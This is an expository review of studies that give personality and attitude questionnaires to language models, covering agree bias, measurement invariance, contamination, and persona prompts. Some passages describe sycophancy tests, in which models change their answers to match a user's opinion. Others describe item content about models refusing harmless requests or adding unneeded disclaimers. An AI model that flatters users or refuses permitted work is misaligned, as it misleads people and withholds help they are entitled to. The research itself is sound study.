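Most personality scales consist of short statements, such as "I worry about things", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To give such a scale to a model, a researcher puts the instructions, a statement and the answer options into a prompt and asks for a single number. She may start a new conversation for each statement or keep them all in one, where the model can make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

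Some statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait. "I keep my cool" belongs to the neuroticism scale, but someone who agrees with it is less neurotic. The researcher therefore flips the answer by subtracting it from 6, so that a 4 becomes a 2, and then averages all the answers. This step is easy to get wrong. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, corrected their earlier audit of models as survey respondents, in which they had not flipped the models' answers to 13 of the 68 items. The correction changed the ranking of the models, but not the conclusion that models couldn't simply replace human respondents.

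The resulting average can be called "neuroticism" only if it passes several checks. The answers should stay about the same when the prompt changes in irrelevant ways, and opposite statements should get opposite answers. The statements should form the same groups as they do in people, and the trait should relate to the answers in the same way. The score should also predict what the model does in some other task.

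### Rewording and reordering

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three established scales, on sexism, racism and morality. They reworded every statement without changing its meaning, and had 150 Americans answer both versions for comparison. Most models gave the same answers to both versions about as often as people did. Changing "Your answer:" to "Your answer?" also had little effect, with most models keeping at least three quarters of their answers.

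Reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers much more, although it doesn't change what the options mean. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28 per cent of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19 per cent on the sexism scale. Two random picks from five options would match 20 per cent of the time. A model that fails this badly has no stable score to interpret. But passing is only weak evidence that the questionnaire measures anything, because a model that agrees with every statement would keep all its answers.

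### Opposite statements, same answer

Reverse-keyed statements can expose a model that agrees with everything. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave three models a 50-item test of the Big Five, the traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They compared the answers with those of about a million people who had taken the test online, using a measure they call agree bias:

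agree bias = average score on ordinary items − average flipped score on reverse-keyed items

A consistent respondent has an agree bias of about 0. One who answers 5 to everything scores 5 on the ordinary items and 1 on the flipped ones, for an agree bias of 4. The human average was close to 0, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, far outside the usual human range. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 per cent of people but not significantly different from them.

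These models are old, but the problem has outlasted them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models and used a simple equation to separate a trait from a habit of agreeing or disagreeing:

answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The key is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Suppose the midpoint is 3 and there is no noise. A respondent with a neuroticism of 4 and no bias answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A respondent with a neuroticism of 3 and a bias of +1 answers 4 to both. If the questionnaire contained only ordinary items, both respondents would score 4, and nobody could tell them apart.

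If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the ordinary items should agree less with the reverse-keyed ones. Before reverse-scoring, the correlations between respondents' average ratings on the two kinds of item were negative in a sample of 20,993 people, ranging from −0.69 to −0.82 across the Big Five traits, but positive in the models, ranging from +0.61 to +0.81. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models to response bias, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items, but the correlations stayed positive without them.

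Most of these models clustered near the midpoint of every trait. If they differed little because developers had tuned them all towards the same calm and helpful character, they should have clustered at low neuroticism and high agreeableness instead. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their typical bias was no larger than a typical person's. The result is therefore a reason to test each new model, and doesn't show that every model fails.

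Meyer and colleagues found the same weakness in tasks where the model chooses between lotteries. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B appears to seek risk. Across 29 scales and tasks, an instrument's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on how many of its items had the trait and the bias favouring different answers. They could even change a model's profile by choosing different items.

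### The expected groups of statements

Factor analysis looks for groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together, and treats each group as a sign of an underlying factor. In people, the 60 statements of the BFI-2, a revised Big Five questionnaire, fall into five groups. The analysis needs many respondents, and it isn't clear what counts as a respondent when there is only one model. Sühr and colleagues used 100 short personas to vary the answers, one of them a vegan who does yoga and works in marketing. In other runs, they fixed the model's first answer and let it continue. None of the three models they tested produced the five groups in any of these settings.

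Sühr and colleagues also specified the expected structure in advance and measured how well it fitted the answers. On one common index, a value of at least 0.95 is acceptable. With a single factor for each trait, GPT-4 scored 0.78 and people scored 0.79, so neither passed. When the researchers divided each trait into its three official sub-traits, the human score rose to 0.90 and GPT-4's fell to 0.55. This divergence is more telling than GPT-4's failure to reach 0.95, since people also fell short of that threshold.

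The requirement behind these comparisons is measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way in different groups. Sühr and colleagues write it as follows:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x stands for the answers, w for the respondent's true level of the trait, v for the group (people or models) and F for the probability distribution of the answers. Once we know the trait level, also knowing the group should not help us predict the answers. For example, if a person and a model are equally extraverted, they should be equally likely to agree with "I feel comfortable around people".

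Researchers usually test this with an equation for each item:

answer to item i = aᵢ + λᵢ × trait + noise

The loading λᵢ is how strongly the trait affects the answer, and the intercept aᵢ is the expected answer when the trait score is zero. Configural invariance, the weakest form of measurement invariance, requires the items to group the same way in both populations. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Without equal intercepts, a model could look more agreeable than the average person merely because its intercepts are higher.

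If invariance fails, either the test doesn't work properly in one of the groups or the construct differs between them, and may not exist in one of them at all. The failure alone doesn't show which. Researchers therefore can't interpret a model's score as they would a person's, but they also can't conclude that models have no personality. Sühr and colleagues never got as far as testing for equal loadings, because no model's answers fitted the basic structure.

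This standard has critics. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls such tests irrelevant to judging models, since human data often fail them too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in models, notes that its underlying human index lacks invariance across cultures, and that the index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the strict requirement. They are right that one failed test shouldn't settle the matter. But when a scale behaves differently in two countries, we already have good reasons to think that people in both have values, whereas it is still an open question whether a model has them.

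Some simulations also pass the weaker test. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people with models given information about those people. Configural invariance held for many combinations of model and information. Where it failed, the items that had to be removed were often reverse-keyed, and the same openness item was repeatedly among them.

### Predicting behaviour in another task

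A scale can pass all these checks and still be useless for predicting what a model does. Jung and colleagues therefore paired each of their scales with an ordinary request:

| Scale | Task | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Whether stereotypical words, such as "warm", appeared more for one sex |
| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods to people moving to a US city | Whether white users got better-off areas than Black users with the same profile |
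| Morality | Advise on everyday dilemmas | Whether the advice upheld values such as care or authority |

The scales first passed a common test in psychology, which checks whether scores on related scales correlate as theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (correlation 0.47), as people do. Two predicted links between sexism and moral values also appeared. From these results alone, a researcher would have concluded that the scales worked.

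But none of the three predicted behaviour. The correlations between scores and tasks were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism, so models with lower scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement like "Women are too easily offended" may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

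Each construct had only one task, and calling a woman warm in a letter is very different from agreeing that women seek power over men. A poor match between scale and task could explain a correlation near zero, but it explains a negative correlation less well. Anyone who used these scores to choose the least biased model might have chosen one of the most biased.

### How words alone produce orderly scores

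The correlation between the sexism and racism scores may come from safety training that makes some models reject offensive statements of every kind. A model may also have learned from published questionnaires which items measure extraversion and which of those are reverse-scored. It can then answer all of them consistently without being extraverted in any sense.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested what 21 models knew about four popular questionnaires. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at naming the trait that an item measures, while guessing among five traits would score 0.2. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-5 for answers that would produce a particular score, it missed by 0.1 points on average, compared with about 1.7 for random answers on a five-point scale.

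The evidence that models had memorised the items themselves was weaker. Given only the name of a questionnaire and an item's number, the average model produced text with a similarity of 0.31 to the real item, about the same as a generic definition of the trait (0.32). But GPT-5 scored 0.56 and filled in an item's missing key word 79 per cent of the time.

A model can work out that "I am talkative" concerns extraversion without having seen it in a questionnaire, so the high scores for naming traits don't prove contamination. Nor does the experiment show that models aim for a particular profile when nobody asks them to. These limits hardly matter for circularity, because knowing which trait an item concerns is enough to make the answers consistent, whether that knowledge comes from the published test or from ordinary English. Rewording the items, as Jung and colleagues did, guards against verbatim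 memory but doesn't change what the items mean.

Psychologists commonly report how well answers hang together as Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it depends on only two numbers, the number of items k and the average correlation r between them:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81, which most researchers would accept. Alpha doesn't depend on why the items correlate, so a shared trait, a habit of agreeing (if few items are reversed) and knowledge of which words go together can all raise it. In the experiment by Sühr and colleagues, Llama 2 reached an alpha of 0.94, higher than the human value of 0.87, although the expected structure fitted its answers very badly.

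A Cronbach's alpha of 0.9 is probable whether the model has the trait or has only learned how people use trait words, so it is little evidence that the model has the trait. Smedslund and colleagues' work on overlapping items suggests the same caution with people, although a person's answers might at least describe her life outside the questionnaire.

More elaborate statistics don't remove the circularity. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports a good fit and equal loadings for simulated men and women. This shows that the simulation treated the items consistently, but not that the items measure anything in real men and women.

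Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored simulated employees on how closely their answers to a work survey resembled those of 263 real employees. The score, from 0 to 1, combined the distribution of answers, the correlations between items, reliability and other features. The best of 47 text-generating models scored 0.813. A Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that generates made-up answers with realistic distributions and correlations, scored 0.824. The copula had an advantage, because it was built with data from 163 of the people it was compared with. Still, the formula has no attitude to work, so human-like statistics can't by themselves show that a model has one.

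### Tests written for models

Some studies have had better results with human scales. Jung and colleagues cite two examples. Coda-Forno and colleagues found acceptable reliability for an anxiety questionnaire in 6 of 12 models. Serapio-García and colleagues, who used personas to create variety, found high reliability and validity for a personality test in 8 of 18. The results vary by model and by scale, so researchers can't apply an older result to a new model without checking it.

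Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) tried to write a better test in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* Their test, TRAIT, has models make decisions instead of describing themselves. They took 71 items from two human questionnaires and used GPT-4 to expand them into 8,000 multiple-choice questions about specific situations. In one, the user takes walks to clear their head, but inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful. Two of the four options suit an extravert. Two psychologists checked 200 of the questions and identified the intended level of the trait 97.5 per cent of the time.

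TRAIT reduced some practical problems. When giving open-ended answers, models refused 54 per cent of the items in a standard Big Five questionnaire but only 3 per cent of TRAIT's Big Five items. Swapping the order of the options changed 34 per cent of the answers on TRAIT, compared with 62 per cent on the standard questionnaire. Paraphrasing the items disrupted the answers about as much on both.

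The evidence that TRAIT measures personality is weaker. To test what they call internal validity, Lee and colleagues told models that they were assistants with, for example, high or low extraversion, and checked whether the scores changed accordingly. The scores usually did, but a model that merely follows instructions would also pass this check.

The answers also varied widely between situations. TRAIT places each description of a trait in five scenarios. For extraversion, the models' five answers split two to three on 53 per cent of the descriptions and all matched on 14 per cent. Five coin tosses would split two to three 62.5 per cent of the time and all match 6 per cent of the time, so the models were only somewhat more consistent than chance. Lee and colleagues reply that people also behave differently in different situations. Small tendencies can still add up to reliable differences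 between models over a thousand questions, but they predict little about any single decision. Answers on narcissism were much more consistent, with all five matching on 61 per cent of the descriptions.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) went further and abandoned human traits. He wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each, and the factors reappeared when he split the data in half.

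He then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five qualities. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09. Unreliable ratings can't explain this, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Raters agreed most about how guarded the models were, yet self-reported guardedness had a correlation of −0.14 with their ratings. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

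Contreras also had language models rate the responses. For responsiveness, the tested models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who used only AI judges might have thought that the questionnaire measured responsiveness. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant, but it is a good reason to include human raters.

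### Starting from what agents do

Another approach uses no questionnaires. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 logs of agents doing jobs such as programming and web research, and analysed a balanced sample of 27,803 from 80 models. A language model labelled the actions in each step, such as planning or executing, and a standard dictionary program counted types of words. Together, these methods produced 318 behavioural features.

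The scaffold can produce many of these features. For example, if it requires the agent to state a plan at every step, the logs will be full of plans. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the effects of each task and scaffold and subtracted them. They kept only features that were stable within a task, carried over to other tasks and differed between models. They derived six factors from the remaining 79 features and called them planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

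These factors barely correlated with the models' Big Five scores, at 0.12 for planfulness with conscientiousness and 0.07 for energy with extraversion. Such correlations are only about 0.30 in people, so the gap between models and people is smaller than the low correlations alone would imply. Planfulness did correlate 0.38 with task success, which at least connects it to something outside the factor analysis.

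McDermott's warning about hopeful names applies here too. A "responsible" model is one that often writes "we", "please" and "thanks", and an "energetic" one writes things like "let me check". If these names don't fit, a low correlation with agreeableness or extraversion is unsurprising and is weak evidence about self-reports. The action labels are also unreliable. When a person labelled 56 of the steps, agreement with the language model was low (kappa = 0.30). The stable differences between models are probably real, since random labelling errors would tend to hide them, but it is less certain which behaviours they reflect.

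### Whether to adapt human tests or replace them

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving a human test to a model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot had died. Their best argument is that psychologists choose and score test items according to how a particular population answers, and that basis is missing for a new kind of respondent. Human-like averages don't supply it. On one Big Five questionnaire, human averages lie between 2.89 and 3.66. If half the items are reverse-scored, a model that answers 4 to everything gets a 3, which is within that range.

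The case for adapting human tests is that they come with a theory of what to measure and decades of evidence about what the scores predict in people. A new test has neither, and its designer can give the factors any names. Jung and colleagues want to keep the theory but test it on realistic tasks. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, would instead apply the statistical methods of human testing to new dimensions, such as how easily a user can talk a model into a false claim. They propose generating new scenarios for each test so that models can't memorise them.

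Contreras's result is awkward for both sides because his items were about models and still failed to predict behaviour. Replacing the human traits is evidently not enough if researchers keep asking models to describe themselves. Observing the behaviour as well matters more, and Jung and colleagues and the advocates of new tests largely agree on this.

Whether to use a human questionnaire also depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to simulate how employees would answer a survey has to give the model that survey, and she should compare its answers with those of real employees and those produced by a simple statistical formula. If she wants to know whether an agent is cautious, she can instead count how often it checks before deleting a file.

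## Testing a personality assigned by prompt

After checking a questionnaire on an unprompted model, a researcher can assign the model a personality and see what changes. In most models, the scores move in the intended direction. How much this reveals about personality depends on how closely the test resembles the wording of the prompt.

### From trait words to a score

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, had models answer in the character of someone who says "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." Many persona studies start from a sentence like this. The researcher adds a questionnaire and averages the model's answers, then repeats the test with the opposite words, such as "introverted", "silent" and "timid", or with no trait words. The difference between the two averages is the effect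 of the persona. The researcher also varies the character's background and the phrasing of the instructions to check whether the effect depends on one prompt.

The inducing sentence shares the word "talkative" with an item from the Big Five Inventory, "I see myself as someone who is talkative", so the model only has to find that word in its instructions to answer the item. Serapio-García and colleagues measured the effect of their prompts with a different questionnaire, the 300-item IPIP-NEO, but its wording also overlaps with their prompts. Their adjectives for high agreeableness include "cooperative", and one of the questionnaire statements they quote is "I value cooperation over competition".

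Prompts and items can also overlap in meaning when they share almost no words. The item "I am the life of the party" shares only the words "I am" with the list of adjectives, but almost anyone would expect a talkative, energetic, bold person to agree with it.

### Measuring the overlap

A researcher can measure shared wording in four steps, and the first three need no answers from the model:

1. Reduce the prompt and the items to word stems, so that "cooperative" matches "cooperation", and count the items that share a stem with the prompt. Count direct opposites too, such as "silent" and "talkative".
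2. Compare meanings with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 for sentences with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
3. Check whether the prompt and the test come from the same source, such as one list of trait adjectives.
4. Run the study and compare each item's shift towards the assigned trait with its overlap.

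For the last step, she can fit a straight line:

shift of item i = a + b × overlap of item i

The intercept, a, estimates how far the score on an item would move if the item shared no wording with the prompt. Suppose items with an overlap of 0.8 move by 2 points on average. If items with an overlap of 0.2 move by only 0.5 points, the intercept is 0, so no effect is expected without shared wording. If they move by 1.7 points, the intercept is 1.6, and most of the effect remains. But items far from the prompt may also be weaker signs of the trait in people, so the researcher should check how strongly each item reflects the trait in human data before attributing a smaller shift to the wording.

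If nearly all the items overlap with the prompt, the researcher needs a different outcome. It should share no stems with the prompt, and people who see only the task should be unable to guess which trait she is studying. She also needs human data linking the trait to the outcome, and should write down the expected direction of that link in advance.

Even an outcome far removed from the prompt's wording may not separate a trait from a stereotype, because the model was trained on a great deal of text about how extraverts behave. The researcher can show the persona to people who don't know the research and ask what such a character would do. If most of them guess the result found in people, a model that follows the persona's wording will probably reproduce it too. Outcomes are most informative when the evidence about people contradicts popular belief.

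### The strongest case for a prompted personality

Serapio-García and colleagues did much more than compare two averages. They first posted their study in 2023 and later added newer models such as GPT-4o. The published version, which covers 18 models, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*.

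The first test used no trait adjectives. Its simulated respondents came from combining 50 short biographies, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 1,250 respondents per model. Each respondent answered the IPIP-NEO, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 scales on related matters such as aggression and creativity. The model answered each item without seeing its earlier answers.

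They then checked convergent validity, meaning that scores from two tests of the same trait correlate strongly, and discriminant validity, meaning that scores for different traits correlate much less. In GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.42 for different traits. This gap of 0.48 passed their threshold of 0.40. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed with a gap of 0.28. Models without instruction tuning failed completely. In the untuned Llama 2 70B, for example, the average correlation for the same trait was 0.00.

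These checks avoid the overlap between a persona and a test, because "I like to remodel homes" contains no trait words, but the two tests still overlap with each other. A model that has learned which statements describe an extravert can answer both questionnaires consistently, and the 11 other scales are also questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves suggest that the skills behind instruction-following and language understanding help models reproduce these patterns. The correlation of 0.42 between different traits is also rather high, since the Big Five are only weakly related in people. A tendency to choose agreeable-sounding answers could produce this correlation.

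The team started with the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's list of 70 trait adjectives, which includes opposites such as "silent" and "talkative", and expanded it to 104. They used these adjectives in prompts to set each personality trait to one of nine levels, for example from "extremely silent" through "a bit silent" to "extremely talkative". GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores moved by an average of 3.5 points when the prompt set one trait at a time, and by 2.5 points when it set all five at once.

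This is an impressive degree of control, but the problem of shared wording is also worst here, because the team matched the adjectives to the sub-traits that the IPIP-NEO measures. A model that merely follows the words should give the same result, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The study also tested the same prompts outside questionnaires by having four models write Facebook posts. A separate program, which other researchers had trained on real people's status updates, rated the personality in the posts. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, well above the 0.38 reported for people.

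The rating program is independent of the questionnaires, which is an improvement. But the prompt still contained the adjectives, and it told the model to write posts that reflected the character's description. Although the team expected the models to draw on deeper associations instead of reusing the adjectives, their examples show some reuse. The prompt for high agreeableness includes "moral" and "honest". In one high-scoring post, the writer calls their mother "the most moral person I know", and in another, the writer calls honesty the most important quality in life. The adjectives for high neuroticism include "nervous" and "depressed", and both were among the most frequent words in the posts that one of the models wrote for extremely neurotic characters.

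The correlation of 0.67 also has a simpler explanation than a trait inside the model. If two scores are related only because both depend on the prompt, we would expect:

correlation of scores ≈ (prompt with questionnaire) × (prompt with posts)

For GPT-4o, the prompted level had an average correlation of 0.97 with the questionnaire and 0.82 with the posts, and multiplying them gives about 0.79. The same calculation for all four models gives an average of about 0.73, which is more than the observed 0.67. The prompt could therefore account for the whole correlation, although this comparison is rough because the 0.67 also includes prompts aimed at other traits. The comparison with people is also unfair, because few people are as extreme as "extremely silent" or "extremely talkative", and a wider range of personalities makes correlations larger.

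| Part of the study | Trait adjectives in the prompt | Outcome | Shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent and discriminant checks | No | Agreement between questionnaires | Between the tests, but not with the prompt |
| Setting trait levels | Yes | IPIP-NEO scores | Severe, because the adjectives match its sub-traits |
| Writing task | Yes | A program's ratings of posts | Reduced, but the posts can repeat the adjectives |

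A stronger version of the writing task would keep the adjectives fixed and vary only the biographies. If the questionnaire scores still predicted the posts, the adjectives couldn't be the reason. The researchers could also delete the adjectives and their synonyms from the posts before rating them.

### When the outcome is a decision

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used outcomes much less closely related to the trait words. (They are a different team from the Han and colleagues who tested models' knowledge of questionnaires.) They first ran 12 instruction-tuned models without trait personas and compared the models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour. In a card game, for example, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some would lose it points. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, was shown a user's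 conflicting opinion and could then change its answer.

Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers could therefore predict very little about what the models would do from their questionnaire scores.

The team then gave the models an agreeable persona. Self-reported agreeableness changed strongly (β = 3.95, p < 0.001), but sycophancy did not (β = 0.03, p = 0.67). These coefficients are easy to misread as changes in score. They come from a logistic regression that used the scores to guess whether the persona was present:

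log-odds that the persona is present = constant + β × standardised score + controls

A β of 3.95 means that an agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of a persona by about 52. The same increase in sycophancy multiplies them by 1.03, so this behaviour hardly predicts the persona, even though the questionnaire score predicts it strongly.

This is what we would expect if the persona changed mainly how the model described itself. However, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across three styles of persona prompt, and some of these values were significant. The choice of task matters too. The team expected agreeable agents to give in to the user, but in the simulated Milgram study from the first section, highly agreeable agents disobeyed sooner. If a model interprets "agreeable" as "kind", the persona gives it no reason to change its answer to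 a moral dilemma. Results from one task can't show that the persona leaves behaviour in general unchanged.

Qwen3-235B, one of the largest models, was also an exception. In it, 82 per cent of the links ran in the human direction, significantly more than chance. GPT-4o reached 68 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 per cent, but chance could explain both. With 12 models, the probability that at least one will exceed a 95 per cent interval by luck is roughly one in four. Still, the higher figures for larger models meant the gap might close as models improved.

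### Questions closer to the task

The same team tested 11 models in a follow-up study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that the Big Five had been the wrong questionnaire, since even in people such broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. They therefore tried the Theory of Planned Behavior, which covers attitudes and intentions towards one particular action. They asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, whereas a Big Five item might ask whether it is cautious in general.

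When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the new questionnaire predicted behaviour about as well as such questionnaires do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 across the risk, honesty and sycophancy tasks. The Big Five predicted almost nothing on the same tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07, so a study using only one of these questionnaires would have reached a very different conclusion about the same models than a study using the other.

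But the better questionnaire is also worded more like the task. A model that has just written that it will turn over cards carefully still has that answer in its context when the game begins. When the team moved the task to a new conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while that for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Across all tasks, the correlation for Qwen 235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

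The team then gave the models 30 characters to play. This made the models' descriptions of themselves more consistent from one conversation to the next, but didn't restore the link between those descriptions and behaviour in any model that had lost it. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Most of the characters were not lists of trait words, so this tests personas in general more than the word "agreeable".

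Neither study settles what current models would do, because both tested models that have since been replaced. The follow-up also came from the original team, so it isn't an independent replication. It does give a practical rule for persona studies, which is to run the questionnaire and the behavioural task in separate conversations.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports an experiment that induced traits by changing the model's internal activations instead of its prompt, and the results matched those for people more closely. Of 19 effects on benchmark performance, 14 ran in the direction expected from research on people. Chance alone would produce at least 14 matches about 3 per cent of the time if the effects were independent, which they probably weren't.

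Because the prompt contained no trait words, the model couldn't simply take the answer from it. But openness and conscientiousness account for all 14 matches, with seven out of eight comparisons each, and the other three comparisons went against expectation. The finding is therefore mainly that models steered towards curiosity and diligence do better on tests. That could reflect a human-like link between personality and ability, or a learned association between such characters and correct answers.

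### How scoring changes the result

How researchers score a questionnaire can matter as much as which one they choose. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, trained models on essays by people with known Big Five profiles, instead of relying only on a prompt. They treated each trait as high or low, which gives 32 possible profiles. On single traits, their results were close to those of earlier studies. But no model reproduced more than 3 of the 32 full profiles, compared with the one expected from guessing.

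The two results are compatible. If a model gets each trait right 62 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right about 9 per cent of the time (0.62⁵), or about 3 profiles in 32. Reported alone, the first figure may suggest that the method half works, and the second that it fails. Rajput and colleagues are right that a study which claims to reproduce a whole personality should report the whole profile. However, the models they tested were small or old, and GPT-4o did much better when Serapio-García's team set all five traits by prompt.

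*PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026) put a target Big Five profile and a detailed life history into the prompt, and measured success with a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO. The main score is 100 minus the average distance from the target in percentile points. The method raised this score by 11.7 points for a model with one billion parameters and by 0.9 for one with three billion. On a measure of the profile's overall shape, one of the two models improved and the other got worse.

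They call their scores proxies specific to this procedure, and add outside benchmarks and a small blinded study with human judges. That caution is appropriate, because when the prompt contains the target and a questionnaire on the same five traits measures how far the model's answers are from that target, the score shows how accurately the model followed the specification. A developer of characters needs to know this, but it isn't evidence that the characters have personalities.

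### What else a trait word brings in

A persona may also change traits it was not meant to change. In *The Personality Illusion*, a persona designed to raise self-regulation affected conscientiousness more than self-regulation, and it lowered agreeableness and openness.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, looked for such side effects in choices instead of self-descriptions. They changed a simulated user's attitude to risk and asked which phone case the user would pick, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. With two options, their measure is simply the difference between two probabilities:

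sensitivity = |P(tangerine, if the user likes risk) − P(tangerine, if the user avoids risk)|

If a risk-seeking user picks tangerine 70 per cent of the time and a cautious one 50 per cent, the sensitivity is 0.20, above the threshold of 0.15. When the prompt didn't mention colour, changing the user's attitude to risk shifted unrelated choices in all 13 models.

The models might have varied their choices because they had to guess the user's taste in colours from something, so the team told five of them that the user had no preference. The choices still shifted by more than the threshold in 38 to 76 per cent of 477 test scenarios, depending on the model. When the prompt instead stated a definite preference, such as one for pewter, the models could follow it, and their choices shifted this much in at most 3.6 per cent of scenarios.

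Irrelevant details can distort the main result of a persona study. Ren and colleagues asked models to simulate users choosing between two investment funds, and added colour labels to the brochures. The labels changed the estimated effect of risk preference by 25.5 percentage points, although the models correctly reported that the user had no colour preference. Asking a model to confirm its persona is therefore a poor check. A better check is to include a choice that the trait should not affect and see whether that choice stays the same.

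Side effects can also include social stereotypes. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe a person who would answer that way, including the person's gender, politics and religion. They then changed the answers to give the highest possible score on psychoticism, which in this questionnaire is closer to coldness and nonconformity than to mental illness.

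The share of non-binary people in GPT-4o's descriptions rose from 29 to 89 per cent, and the share with progressive politics rose from 35 to 98 per cent. Almost nobody in GPT-3.5's descriptions was non-binary in either condition. The stereotype therefore differs between models, so a researcher can't correct for it in one model with a figure from another.

If someone used such a persona to study how psychoticism affects voting, the result could come from the politics that GPT-4o had attached to the trait, yet look like a finding about personality. The experiment doesn't prove that GPT-4o adds these details without being asked, because the prompt requested a gender and a political view. A researcher can check by asking for the details after the main task, or by fixing them in advance and seeing whether the effect remains. Fixing them works only if the model follows the instructions, and the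 results on phone cases suggest that "no particular political view" would be the hardest instruction to enforce.

### Personality types as a way to improve agents

Some researchers assign personalities to make agents more useful. *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (Besta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or distinctions, such as thinking or feeling. The team acknowledges that psychologists have long criticised the indicator's validity. The prompts ranged from a short tag such as "Respond from an ISFP perspective" to a detailed profile that never mentioned Myers-Briggs.

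The team reports that "feeling" types wrote more emotional stories, while "thinking" types played strategic games more rigidly. They compared the types with agents given no special role and with agents told to be experts in the field. These findings mix two different claims.

The engineering claim is that a personality prompt makes an agent better at a given job. This can be true even if the agent has no personality, and shared wording doesn't undermine it. The two comparison groups help test the claim, but the design lacks a third, in which an agent gets the plain instruction "write with warmth and emotional detail". That group would show whether the personality type adds anything beyond that instruction.

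Testing 16 types also risks picking a winner by luck. If all the types performed equally well, the best of the 16 would still score about 1.8 standard errors above average. A developer should therefore choose the best type on one set of tasks and check that its advantage holds on another.

The team found that personality hardly changed results on standard benchmarks for facts and reasoning, and then selected tasks they expected it to affect. This is sensible for a developer, because it shows where the method is worth using. But it limits the claim that personality has consistent effects "across diverse tasks", since the team had set aside tasks where it had little effect.

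The psychological claim is that the agents exhibit the traits of their assigned type, as people of that type would. The main evidence is that GPT-4o mini, given each of the 16 profiles, answered a 60-item online personality test in the expected way. The types separated clearly on three of the four distinctions and less clearly on sensing versus intuition. But the prompt for each test question included the type's description and four examples of that type's opinions, one for each distinction, so the model already had sample answers.

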